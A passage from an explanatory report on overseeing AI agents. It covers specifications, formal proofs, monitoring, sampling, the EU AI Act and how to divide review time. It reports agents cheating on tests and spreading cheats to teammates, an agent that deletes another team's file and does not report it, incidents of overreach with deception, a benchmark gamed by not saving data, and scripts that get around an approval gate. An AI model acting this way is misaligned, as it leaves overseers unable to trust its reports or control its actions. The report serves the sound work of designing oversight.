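| Safety lead | 26 percentage points |
| Both | 32 percentage points |

The specification alone did not make agents more likely to test the finished program or discover that it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work. The safety lead increased testing, which suggests that a written requirement works better when somebody has the job of checking the assembled result against it. In a second task, building a news recommender, combining the specification with a safety lead was again the most reliable remedy, and each had mixed results alone.

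The researchers tested only Anthropic's models. An agent wrote the specification, so the results may not apply to one written by a person. Because the goals were incompatible, every gain in safety also cost money. The researchers counted these gains as improvements because they brought the teams' choices closer to those of a single agent. A hospital could have avoided relying on the judgment of either the teams or the single agent by stating which goal took priority.

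### What a proof leaves for people to check

A formal property is a statement in logic about what a program does, and it can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. Proving such a property used to take experts years for a single program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). At the 200 lines an hour that Nichols recommends for inspecting code, one person would need 900,000 hours to read them.

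Nobody has to read the proofs, because a program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for AI, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker does almost all of the verification, and people do the validation, deciding whether the proved property is the one they need.

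EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if it fails. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that the program would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This guarantee is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't cover whether the output is correct. For example, an image library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy it.

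Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Before anyone can prove that a library keeps photographs the right way up, for example, somebody has to write that rule down.

A proof also depends on a description of the computer. Anthropic's proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are other types of processor. Leip's team proved a property for an x86 program from start to finish. Their theorem assumes a particular processor and allows the program to crash while starting up,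 before its main part begins. Leip states these limits, but someone who knew only that the program had a proof might expect the proof to guarantee more.

AI can also write the property and the description of the program, but then an agent is again checking its own understanding. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company works on formal verification, describe a test in *The proof is in the spec* in which Claude had to model part of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude instead reproduced a model from a well-known research paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd works.

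Their clearest example of a bad property starts from the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system translated the claim into formal logic but added that *x* must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The checker correctly accepted the proof, because the mistake was in the formal statement.

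Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the software's checks, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. The proofs in those files could be valid, but they would prove a different statement.

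Leip points out that the statements people have to check are much smaller than the proofs, so a person can spend hours on one important page instead of skimming millions of lines. To catch an impossible assumption, the reviewer can look for one real case that satisfies it. To find out what a property leaves out, the reviewer can break the program on purpose and see whether the property still holds. For example, if a property still holds for a library that turns photographs upside down, it doesn't check their orientation. Choosing which faults to try still takes someone who knows what the library is for.

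## Which checks have to stay downstream?

An upstream check ends before the work starts, so it can't catch anything that goes wrong afterwards. Perfect instructions for an online shop's complaints agent, for example, can become outdated the next day if the shop's courier changes its delivery promise. Agents can also interfere with one another, depart from a sound plan, or make mistakes while carrying it out. Somebody has to look for these problems during the work or in its results, or build software that does.

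Better preparation reduces the need for downstream checks but can't remove it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes two gaps that remain even when a program is proven to meet its specification. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. To be sure of closing it, they would have to decide in advance how the program should behave in every situation, and people often discover what they want only when they see a particular case. For example, a company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid a four-figure one. The model gap is the difference between the conditions developers assumed and the real ones. Developers can describe the conditions in more detail, but they can't tell from the description whether it is complete.

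People can close both gaps for very limited tasks. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and engineers can state the right answer for each. Checking every pair would establish only whether the circuit adds correctly, not whether it works when hot.

### Changes, interactions and faults

Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that passes its tests and runs correctly on a graphics processor until an update to other software reduces the memory available. The program then crashes, although nobody made a mistake when approving it. An expiry date on the assumption about memory would have helped only if someone had happened to recheck that assumption between the update and the crash.

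Interactions are hard to foresee because each part can behave well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could pass an automated check by cheating instead of solving the task. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A company that tested each agent separately would have found little cheating, and it could not have learned how cheating spreads from any single agent's plan. Vaid told some agents that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, which may have encouraged cheating, so the rates could be lower in ordinary use.

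Execution faults are more mundane. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It correctly read the reviews already there, but then ignored them and added every review, including the old ones. Mitchell and colleagues list similar faults, such as calling the right tool with the wrong settings or misreporting what a tool returned.

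### Agents that depart from their instructions

An agent may also complete a task in a way its user would never have allowed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

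Choosing the model is an upstream decision, and these figures suggest it matters a lot. But if a company's agents did 1,000 tasks a day that resembled Gray Swan's, even the best model would cheat on about eight of them, and the company would still have to identify those eight.

A rule against cheating helps too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a rule. Agents also searched the web for answers less and probed the test's own computers more, so a monitor that looked only for web searches would have missed much of the remaining cheating.

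METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that went far beyond the scope OpenAI had set for them in a test. Agents may also hide what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases don't show how common such behaviour is, but they are a good reason to check an agent's report against records that the agent can't edit.

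### The case for oversight during execution

Mitchell and colleagues want people to oversee agents while the agents work, partly because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. They also point out that checking the finished output may come too late to prevent a damaging action, and that some errors don't show in the output. Testing long sequences of actions beforehand, they add, costs much more than testing single answers.

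Much of their own paper casts doubt on whether people can check actions during execution. An overseer is usually trying to get other work done, and has to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Approval also becomes a habit, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The argument is a convincing case for checking actions as they happen, but it doesn't show that a person should do most of the checking.

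Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and they propose several ways to do so:

- Developers can limit what an agent may do without approval and leave routine checks to software.
- An agent can finish a unit of related work, then show all its changes together instead of asking about each one.
- Overseers can write down their own answer before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it influences them less.
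- Employers can require breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills.

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them together on agents. It also concedes that people may dislike systems that discourage them from relying on AI, and that tracking how fast overseers approve requests is a form of workplace surveillance.

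Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output, which would at least show whether oversight works. If a manager plants 20 errors over a month and the reviewer finds 15, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a margin of roughly 19 percentage points either way. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the estimate will be misleading. Someone also has to remove the five missed errors before they reach a customer.

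Measuring oversight matters even more if developers treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired overseer may approve whatever is easy to skim, and that training on those approvals would produce agents whose plans are easier to skim and harder to question. They have not observed this in a particular product.

Gray Swan's 0.8% figure partly supports the view that better models will make this oversight unnecessary for work that people can easily undo. But better models strengthen the case for automated monitoring more than the case for human watching, because people find it harder to stay alert for an error that turns up eight times in 1,000 tasks than for one that turns up 600 times.

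### Comparing the output with something else

Wu and colleagues had 20 regular users of AI agents review tasks an agent had completed, such as screening job applicants and sorting news articles. Every task contained an error, either in the user's request or in the agent's work. In half of the 46 sessions, participants saw only the chat, which showed the agent's progress and results. In the other half, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps, with each step's inputs and outputs.

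In 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone, participants correctly judged that the task had failed. With the diagram, they did so in 15 of 23. The researchers also recorded how participants did the review.

| What the participant did | Sessions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No visible checking | 3 | 0 |
| Looked only at the output | 10 | 1 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 2 | 0 |
| Looked at both, without comparing them | 8 | 4 |
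| Compared sources, such as the request and the output | 23 | 17 |

The agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe, but one participant assumed it had done the job after seeing three CVs in a folder and three rows in the finished spreadsheet. The diagram helped little with that mistake, because the agent had followed the right steps using a wrong fact. It helped much more when the request listed the wrong destinations for two groups of articles. Five of six participants noticed this with the diagram, compared with one of six without it.

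With only ten sessions, the true success rate for looking at the output alone could plausibly be as high as 45%. Participants also chose how to review, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with. The comparison between chat and diagram is stronger evidence because the researchers decided who saw which. Every task had failed, so someone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score, and the study doesn't measure how often cross-checking makes people reject good work.

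### What a sample can find

When nobody can check all of the output, people can check a random sample. Suppose an error affects a share *q* of outputs, and a reviewer who sees an affected output notices the error with probability *c*, the catch rate. Each output in the sample then has a chance *qc* of revealing the error. The chance that a sample of *m* outputs reveals it at least once is

1 − (1 − qc)ᵐ

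For a 95% chance of finding the error, the sample has to contain

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − qc)

outputs, or about 3/*qc* when *qc* is small. If the error affects 5% of outputs and reviewers notice it 80% of the time, *qc* is 0.04 and the answer is 74. The last column below assumes that reviewing one output takes five minutes.

| Share of outputs affected | Sample needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 6 hours |
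| 1% | 373 | 31 hours |
| 0.1% | About 3,740 | 312 hours |

Sampling can therefore find common errors after people review a few outputs, but finding rare ones takes a very large sample. Careless reviewing makes the required sample larger still, and halving the catch rate roughly doubles it. If reviewers find no problem in 74 outputs, an error affecting 5% of outputs is unlikely, but one affecting 0.1% could easily remain, because the sample had only a 6% chance of finding it.

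The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much damage occurs before a sample catches an error. If the shop's agent sends 2,000 replies a day and a clerk reads 74 of them as they go out, each bad reply has a 3.7% chance of being read and an 80% chance of being noticed if it is read, or about a 3% chance of being caught. On average, the agent will send about 34 bad replies by the time the clerk notices one, whether the error is common or rare. An error affecting 5% of replies produces 34 bad ones in about a third of a day, and one affecting 0.1% takes 17 days. The shop can apologise to 34 customers, but sampling would be a poor safeguard for actions that nobody can undo.

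Sampling is much more efficient when people know where to look. If all the errors in the 0.1% case occur in orders to islands, which make up 2% of orders, then 5% of island orders are affected and a sample of 74 is enough. The shop should still sample other orders at random, because they may contain errors nobody suspects.

### Monitors that stop working

Software can check every output, but people then depend on the checking software. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, examined six months of records from a healthcare practice where AI agents wrote the scheduling, payroll and note-taking software. The woman who ran the project had no formal training in software and could not have reviewed the code. She approved each proposed approach, had a separate agent review the changes, and tried new features on a private copy before releasing them.

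This worked well for pages and forms she could try for herself. The clearest failures were in functions she couldn't see, such as backups, monitoring and automatic recovery:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, without checking that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and gave no sign of failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
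- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

People can easily produce the same kind of faulty report by accident. If 20 of 100 checks stop running and 78 of the other 80 pass, a report that counts only the checks that ran shows a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78 of the 100 checks passed.

Ferris and Bonilla looked for incidents in which a check had misled people, so their list can't show how often monitors fail or whether these functions fail more than others. The list also comes from one operator and one system. But the failures are simple enough to happen elsewhere, and reviewing a plan would not show whether last night's backup works.

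They suggest asking whether a check observes the result people care about, whether there is evidence that it ran, whether its report counts missing results, and what limits there are on what it can do when it is wrong. For a backup, observing the result could mean restoring the files to a spare computer and opening them. Limits matter because a faulty monitor that is allowed to restart a payroll system can stop people being paid, whereas one that is only allowed to raise an alarm can waste someone's time.

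The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," so she also recreated past failures to see whether the tests would detect them.

### Jobs for monitors and jobs for people

Monitors are best at comparing facts quickly, repeatedly and without getting tired. People are needed when a decision depends on what the organisation wants or on knowledge the software lacks. For the shop's complaints agent, the work might divide like this.

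| Problem after approval | Job for a monitor | Job for a person |
|---|---|---|
| The courier changes its promise | Compare the instructions with the courier's current terms every night | Decide what to offer customers who ordered before the change |
| Two agents refund the same parcel | Block a second refund for any order | Decide which agent should handle such cases |
| A refund never reaches the customer | Compare the agent's refunds with the bank's records | Contact the bank and the customer |
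| The agent closes complaints without solving them | Flag customers who write again within a week | Read some of the replies and judge whether they help |

The bank's records are useful here because the agent doesn't write them. Krentsel and colleagues recommend having agents write a monitor for every important requirement and assumption that software can observe. They add that these monitors may leave out anything missing from the specification, so people should review them and add independent data sources. Each alarm needs a response that people have agreed on in advance, such as pausing the work or returning to an earlier version.

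Some cases should go to a person even when nothing has clearly gone wrong. An agent that has handled thousands of refunds under $100 has good reason to ask before issuing its first four-figure refund. The amount may be correct, but nobody has yet decided whether the agent should pay refunds that large without approval.

### Using failures to correct the specification

Correcting a bad output helps one customer, but someone has to find out why it was bad to protect the others. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish three causes, each needing a different repair. If the shop's instructions were clear and the agent still refunded the wrong person, engineers should correct the software and add a test for that mistake. If the agent followed the instructions and the manager dislikes the result, the instructions need to change. If the courier's terms had changed from what the shop assumed, someone should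 correct the record and add a monitor to detect further changes.

One failure can have several causes. In one reported test, an AI system had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The system made the store about six times faster by not saving the values. The test used predictable values, so the program could recreate them when asked, and it passed every correctness check. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever a user gives the store, and the test values were unlike real ones. Developers have to correct both the requirements and the test values, because a new requirement does little good if the test can't detect when a program breaks it.

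At the healthcare practice, the operator had agents repair each confirmed failure, search for similar problems elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. The agents could also propose lessons for later sessions, but kept only those she approved. Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with published security guidance that nobody had consulted when building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 concerns. This suggests that a team can build a fairly broad set of checks from its own failures and reviews, although it doesn't show that the software was secure.

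Lessons from failures go out of date like any other part of a specification. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a rule that doubles the waiting time for a slow web service. Once engineers repair the service, the rule only delays the discovery of new faults.

When agents work in teams, people who find a cheat should also remove it from any record that other agents can read. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work, so people may also need to restart the agents that have already seen the cheat.

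### What EU law requires during use

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight during execution a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

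An organisation would probably fall short of this standard if it approved a high-risk system's plan and then left the system to run unattended. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it allows oversight measures to vary with the system's risks and autonomy. It is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

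These duties do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, but lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

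Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that a checklist is simple to apply but may not show whether the risks have fallen. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but the button helps only if someone notices when to press it. The inspector could learn more by planting an error and timing how long the overseer takes to find it and stop the system.

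## How should a fixed amount of review time be divided?

Reviewing specifications, sampling outputs and investigating monitors' alarms all take time, often from the same people, so an organisation has to decide which checks are worth doing. Researchers have studied a factory version of this decision since the 1960s.

### Where to inspect on a production line

When any stage of production may introduce a defect, a factory that inspects after every stage spends a lot on inspection, but one that inspects only at the end may put a lot of work into an item that the first stage ruined. In *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011) divide the problem into how many inspection points a line needs and where to put them. Each extra stage doubles the number of possible arrangements, and they found that comparing all of them was of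 limited use beyond 18 workstations.

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that a factory minimizes the combined cost of inspection and scrap by inspecting either every item or none at each possible point, so managers only have to choose where to inspect. Deming reached the same all-or-none answer for purchased parts.

In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, Trippi (1968) worked through the example of a hypothetical production line with 48 identical stages. At each stage, 5% of items acquired a repairable defect and 2% acquired an unrepairable one. Each defective item that left the factory cost $20.

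| Inspection points | Cost per batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | $19,386 |
| One, at the end | $4,548 |
| Two | $3,775 |
| Four (the best number) | $3,580 |
| Eight | $3,662 |

The best four points were almost evenly spaced, after the 10th, 21st, 34th and last stages. Their exact position hardly mattered, as costs differed by less than 0.1% when Trippi tried several roughly even arrangements of six points. Using twice the best number of points added only 2% to the cost. But when he made each stage more expensive than the one before, the best number rose to 18, with the points closer together towards the end, where a defect wasted more work.

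Trippi assumed that inspectors never miss a defect and that each stage produces defects independently. His model therefore leaves out problems such as a faulty specification that spoils many items at once. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, surveyed 89 papers on the problem and found that many also assumed perfect inspection, which they call unrealistic. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for inspectors' mistakes. They found that the best policy at a stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but that it is sometimes more complicated.

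### Spacing reviews of an agent's work

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask a similar question about an agent that builds a document or web page in steps. A person can review the draft only a few times, and the longer the agent works alone, the further it drifts from what the person wants. If reviews took no time, the best schedule would space them almost evenly. But later drafts are longer and take more time to read. Luo and Ding prove that, under their assumptions, the gaps between reviews should therefore stay the same or grow as the work goes on.

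The experiments compared early and late reviews on ten-step tasks, with three reviews per task. On ten web pages, reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6 gave an average quality score of 7.74 out of 10, compared with 6.58 for reviews after steps 7, 8 and 9 and 4.36 for no review. When the agent wrote sections of 40 research papers, the early and late schedules scored almost the same, but the late one required 60% more reading than the best early one. Language models did the reviewing and scoring, so the experiments do not show how people would perform.

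Trippi's rising costs are a reason to check more often towards the end, when the work is more expensive, but Luo and Ding's longer drafts are a reason to check less often then, because they take longer to read. A team has to find out whether the cost of the work or the reading time grows faster in its own case.

Intermediate checks also help people find the cause of a failure. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that the earlier a step occurs in a long process, the less information the final result contains about it. In one example, a chip passes through 50 stages, and final tests on 10,000 wafers can reveal problems only in about the last 47 stages, so engineers would need at least one earlier check to learn about the first few. Emadi finds that evenly spaced checks work best when every stage obscures the evidence equally.

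### The marginal-hour rule

Trippi's first inspection point saved $14,838 per batch, the second $773, the third $155 and the fourth $40. Review hours bring falling returns too, which suggests a simple rule: spend the next hour where it averts the most expected harm, then recalculate. For any check,

harm averted per hour = P × C × H / T

- *P* is the chance that there is a fault to find.
- *C* is the chance that the check catches it.
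- *H* is the harm that people can still prevent when the check ends.
- *T* is the number of hours the check takes.

A team that follows the rule doesn't need to know its total budget in advance, because it will have done the most valuable work first whenever time runs out. *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* gives an exact version of the rule for statistical sampling, ordering the items so that the estimate is as precise as possible for the resources used, wherever sampling stops. The rule applies less exactly to review, because a specification review stopped halfway may find nothing.

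A more serious problem is that tasks can affect one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person who answers their questions. It proves that no policy that scores each task separately is always best, because answering one agent keeps the others waiting. An agent may also benefit from asking early if it has other work to do while it waits. The paper's method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The study concerns missing information rather than errors, but reviewers with a queue of waiting agents face the same difficulty, so their *H* should account for the delay.

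The simplest alternative is to give every item equal attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything. The experiment tested agents that were misbehaving covertly, so the gain may differ in ordinary work.

### A worked example

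In this invented example, a company has ten specifications, each of which drives 500 agent tasks. Each specification has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and a fault spoils 20% of that specification's tasks, or 100. Without checks, the company should expect 10 × 0.1 × 100 = 100 bad tasks out of 5,000.

Reviewing a specification takes two hours and catches 60% of faults. It averts

0.1 × 0.6 × 100 / 2 = 3 bad tasks an hour

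Alternatively, the agent can complete 12 tasks and wait while someone reads them, much like first-article inspection in a factory. The reading takes an hour. The reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing each bad output and can stop the run. If the specification is faulty, the sampling formula gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.7)¹², or about 84%, that the reviewer notices at least one bad output. About 98 of the remaining 488 tasks would have been bad, so the reading averts

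0.1 × 0.84 × 98 / 1 ≈ 8 bad tasks an hour

In ten hours, the company could either read the first outputs from all ten specifications and prevent about 82 bad tasks, or review five of the specifications and prevent 30.

The rule also shows how many outputs to read. Reading the first six from a specification takes half an hour and prevents about six bad tasks, while reading the next six prevents only about two more. A company with five hours should therefore read six outputs from each of ten specifications, which prevents about 59 bad tasks, rather than twelve from each of five, which prevents about 41.

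#### When the order reverses

Small changes to the example can make the specification review the better choice.

| Situation | Averted per hour by specification review | Averted per hour by reading 12 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits after 12 tasks | 3 | 8 |
| The agent has finished 250 tasks before the reviewer stops it | 3 | 4 |
| Half of all faults leave the outputs looking right | 3 | 4 |
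| All 500 tasks run at once and nobody can undo them | 3 | 0 |
| No fault shows in the outputs | 3 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the reviewer may well find the fault, but the harm has already happened, so *H* is zero. In the last row, *C* is zero, as it was for the clerk who compared the flu letters with an outdated register. The specification review keeps its 3 in that row only if the reviewer consults something besides the specification, such as a current contract.

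Bad tasks also differ in how much harm they do. If one specification controls payments and each of its bad tasks does five times the usual harm, a two-hour review of it would prevent as much harm per hour as stopping 15 ordinary bad tasks. That review would then come before reading the first outputs from any of the other nine specifications.

### Four questions for any pipeline

Few teams can estimate all these numbers, but four questions cover most of what changes the answer.

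1. How many times will the machine reuse the specification?
2. Can people undo the harm?
3. Does the fault show in the outputs?
4. How quickly do the facts behind the specification change?

The benefit of reviewing a specification depends on how many tasks use it. A reviewer who reads 12 outputs an hour and can correct only those prevents 12 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 0.17 bad tasks an hour. Reviewing the specification prevents more only if more than 28 tasks use it. If only five tasks use it, someone should read the five outputs instead.

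People can learn from the first few bad results if they can undo them. Otherwise, they have to check the instruction before the machine acts on it, even if the machine will use it only once.

Reading outputs helps only if faults are visible in them. In the example, it beats specification review as long as at least 37% of faults show in the outputs. Teams can estimate their own share by checking how many past failures someone could have noticed from the output alone.

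A single review at the start is less valuable when facts change quickly. Suppose a specification drives 50 tasks a week for ten weeks. At the start of each week after the first, there is a 2% chance that a fact it relies on changes, and each change spoils 20% of the remaining tasks. The company should expect about nine bad tasks from these changes, none of which a first-day review could prevent, compared with ten from faults present at the start.

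We can try the questions on one case from each field. Three are familiar. The fourth comes from *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), which describes an agent that tries to improve the models that rank advertisements. The agent works in five stages, and at the end of each an engineer can approve the work, ask for changes or end the session.

| | Welded panels at General Motors | The school in Minab | CrowdStrike's rule file | The advertising agent |
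|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Every panel | One site, though the same update process served the whole list | Millions of computers | Every training run in a session |
| Can people undo the harm? | Cheaply, until the car is welded together | No | Not by withdrawing the file | Yes, before launch, at the cost of computing time |
| Does the fault show? | A missing nut does | Only against a recent image or map | Yes, as a crash | A weak model does, but a wrong objective may not |
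| How fast do things change? | The feeder can jam at any weld | Slowly, over years | Attackers' methods change constantly | Users and advertisements change often |
| Where people's time should go first | Designing a check for every weld | Comparing the entry with an outside source before the strike | Watching a small first group | Checking the objective, then the early results |

Dividing review time by reuse alone would have given the Minab target entry too little. A strike uses a target entry once, so reviewing the entry protects only one building, but the review still justified far more than an hour because nobody could undo the strike. At CrowdStrike, the fault was so visible that a staged release would probably have achieved more than extra hours of reading rule files.

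The advertising agent shows why one pipeline may need both kinds of check. An engineer who looks at test results after each stage can spot a model that performs badly. But if the team has told the agent to maximise the wrong thing, the results will improve at every stage and the engineer will have no reason to end the session.

These questions are a rule of thumb and need testing. In *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, Peters and Williams (1984) tested five rules of thumb for placing inspections on a production line. For several, the condition that was supposed to make the rule work was not associated with how well it performed. A team should therefore compare the answers with its own record of failures before reorganising its reviews.

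### Measuring catch rates with planted errors

In the worked example, reading outputs is no longer the best use of review time if reviewers notice only 15% of bad outputs instead of 70%. Such a low rate is possible, since Anthropic's testers caught no more than 15% of dangerous commands when approving prompts, although that is a different task from reading finished work.

A manager can measure the real rate as Anthropic did, by planting harmless errors without telling reviewers where they are. The errors should go in specifications as well as outputs, because a reviewer who is good at spotting bad outputs may be poor at noticing missing rules. Some of the specification errors should be outdated facts.

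The number of errors to plant depends on how precisely the decision requires the catch rate to be known. Twenty are enough to distinguish a 70% catch rate from a 15% one, since reviewers would find about 14 in the first case and three in the second, but too few to distinguish 70% from 60%. In the worked example, measuring the catch rate of specification review precisely would be of little use, because even a perfect review would avert only five bad tasks an hour.

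When dividing review time, a reviewer's average error rate may matter more than how much their performance varies. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, modelled production lines with imperfect inspectors. Under some conditions, the best number and position of inspections depended heavily on an inspector's steady error rate but little on variation in the inspector's performance.

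A manager should also count how often reviewers reject good work. Jarmak points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than 160 hours to clear them, and the allocation has to include that time.

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Jarmak therefore recommends that people also examine a sample of cases that the monitor did not flag, including the kinds it seems most likely to miss. When a customer reports a bad result, the team can also ask which check should have caught it and add a similar case to the next round of tests.

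### When to move effort again

In the worked example, finding 12 good outputs lowers the chance that the specification is faulty from 10% to about 1.8%. Reading 12 more would prevent only 1.4 bad tasks, so the reviewer should move to a specification that nobody has checked, where the first hour prevents eight. The reviewer could also decide after each output whether to continue or move on. *Optimal Inspection Policy in Sequential Screening* works out such a policy for factories, where an inspector decides after each item whether to inspect another or reject the rest of the batch.

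The best kind of check can also change during a review. If half of all faults don't show in the outputs, 12 good outputs rule out most of the visible faults but none of the hidden ones. Another hour of reading outputs would avert about 0.7 bad tasks, compared with 1.8 for an hour of specification review. The reviewer should start with the outputs, then review the specification while the run waits.

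Changes outside the review can also be a reason to recalculate. Jarmak advises measuring a monitor again after any important change to the agents, their tools or the mix of work. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues similarly note that machines need less inspection while they are in good condition and more as they wear out. Inspections can also change the risk, for example when an inspector finds a weak section of pipeline and engineers repair it. *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection* (2026) argues that fixed inspection routes cannot account for this.

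Areas that seem safe still need occasional random checks, as a supplier's parts do after a factory stops inspecting every one. Perhaps a tenth of review time would be enough for these areas, though the right share depends on how quickly the work changes.

### Time and authority to stop the work

In the worked example, reading the first outputs averts eight bad tasks an hour because the reviewer can stop the run. If the reviewer could only correct the outputs they had read, the figure would fall to 0.17, so almost all of the benefit comes from the authority to stop.

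Giving one person the review time and another the authority to stop the run can waste much of this benefit. If the agent completes 250 tasks an hour and the reviewer has to wait two hours for a manager's decision, the run will be over before the manager replies. A manager who has no time to read outputs won't know when to stop the run. One person should have both the time and the authority, or the reviewer should at least be able to pause the run until someone with more authority decides.

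Jarmak found that this authority can easily exist in name but not in practice. She had built a queue to hold decisions that her agents were not allowed to make without a person, but an audit found ways around it, including scripts that carried on when a required component was missing. "A gate that cannot change execution records assent and nothing more," she writes. She acknowledges that no strong study supports her advice on making such gates effective, but the arithmetic in the example leads to the same conclusion.

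If one doubtful case halts every agent in a company, managers will soon press reviewers not to raise doubts. Jarmak recommends deciding in advance what will pause, who will decide, and what will allow the work to restart. Pausing only the runs that use the suspect specification should usually be enough. She also suggests putting a real rejection through the system to see whether the work stops.
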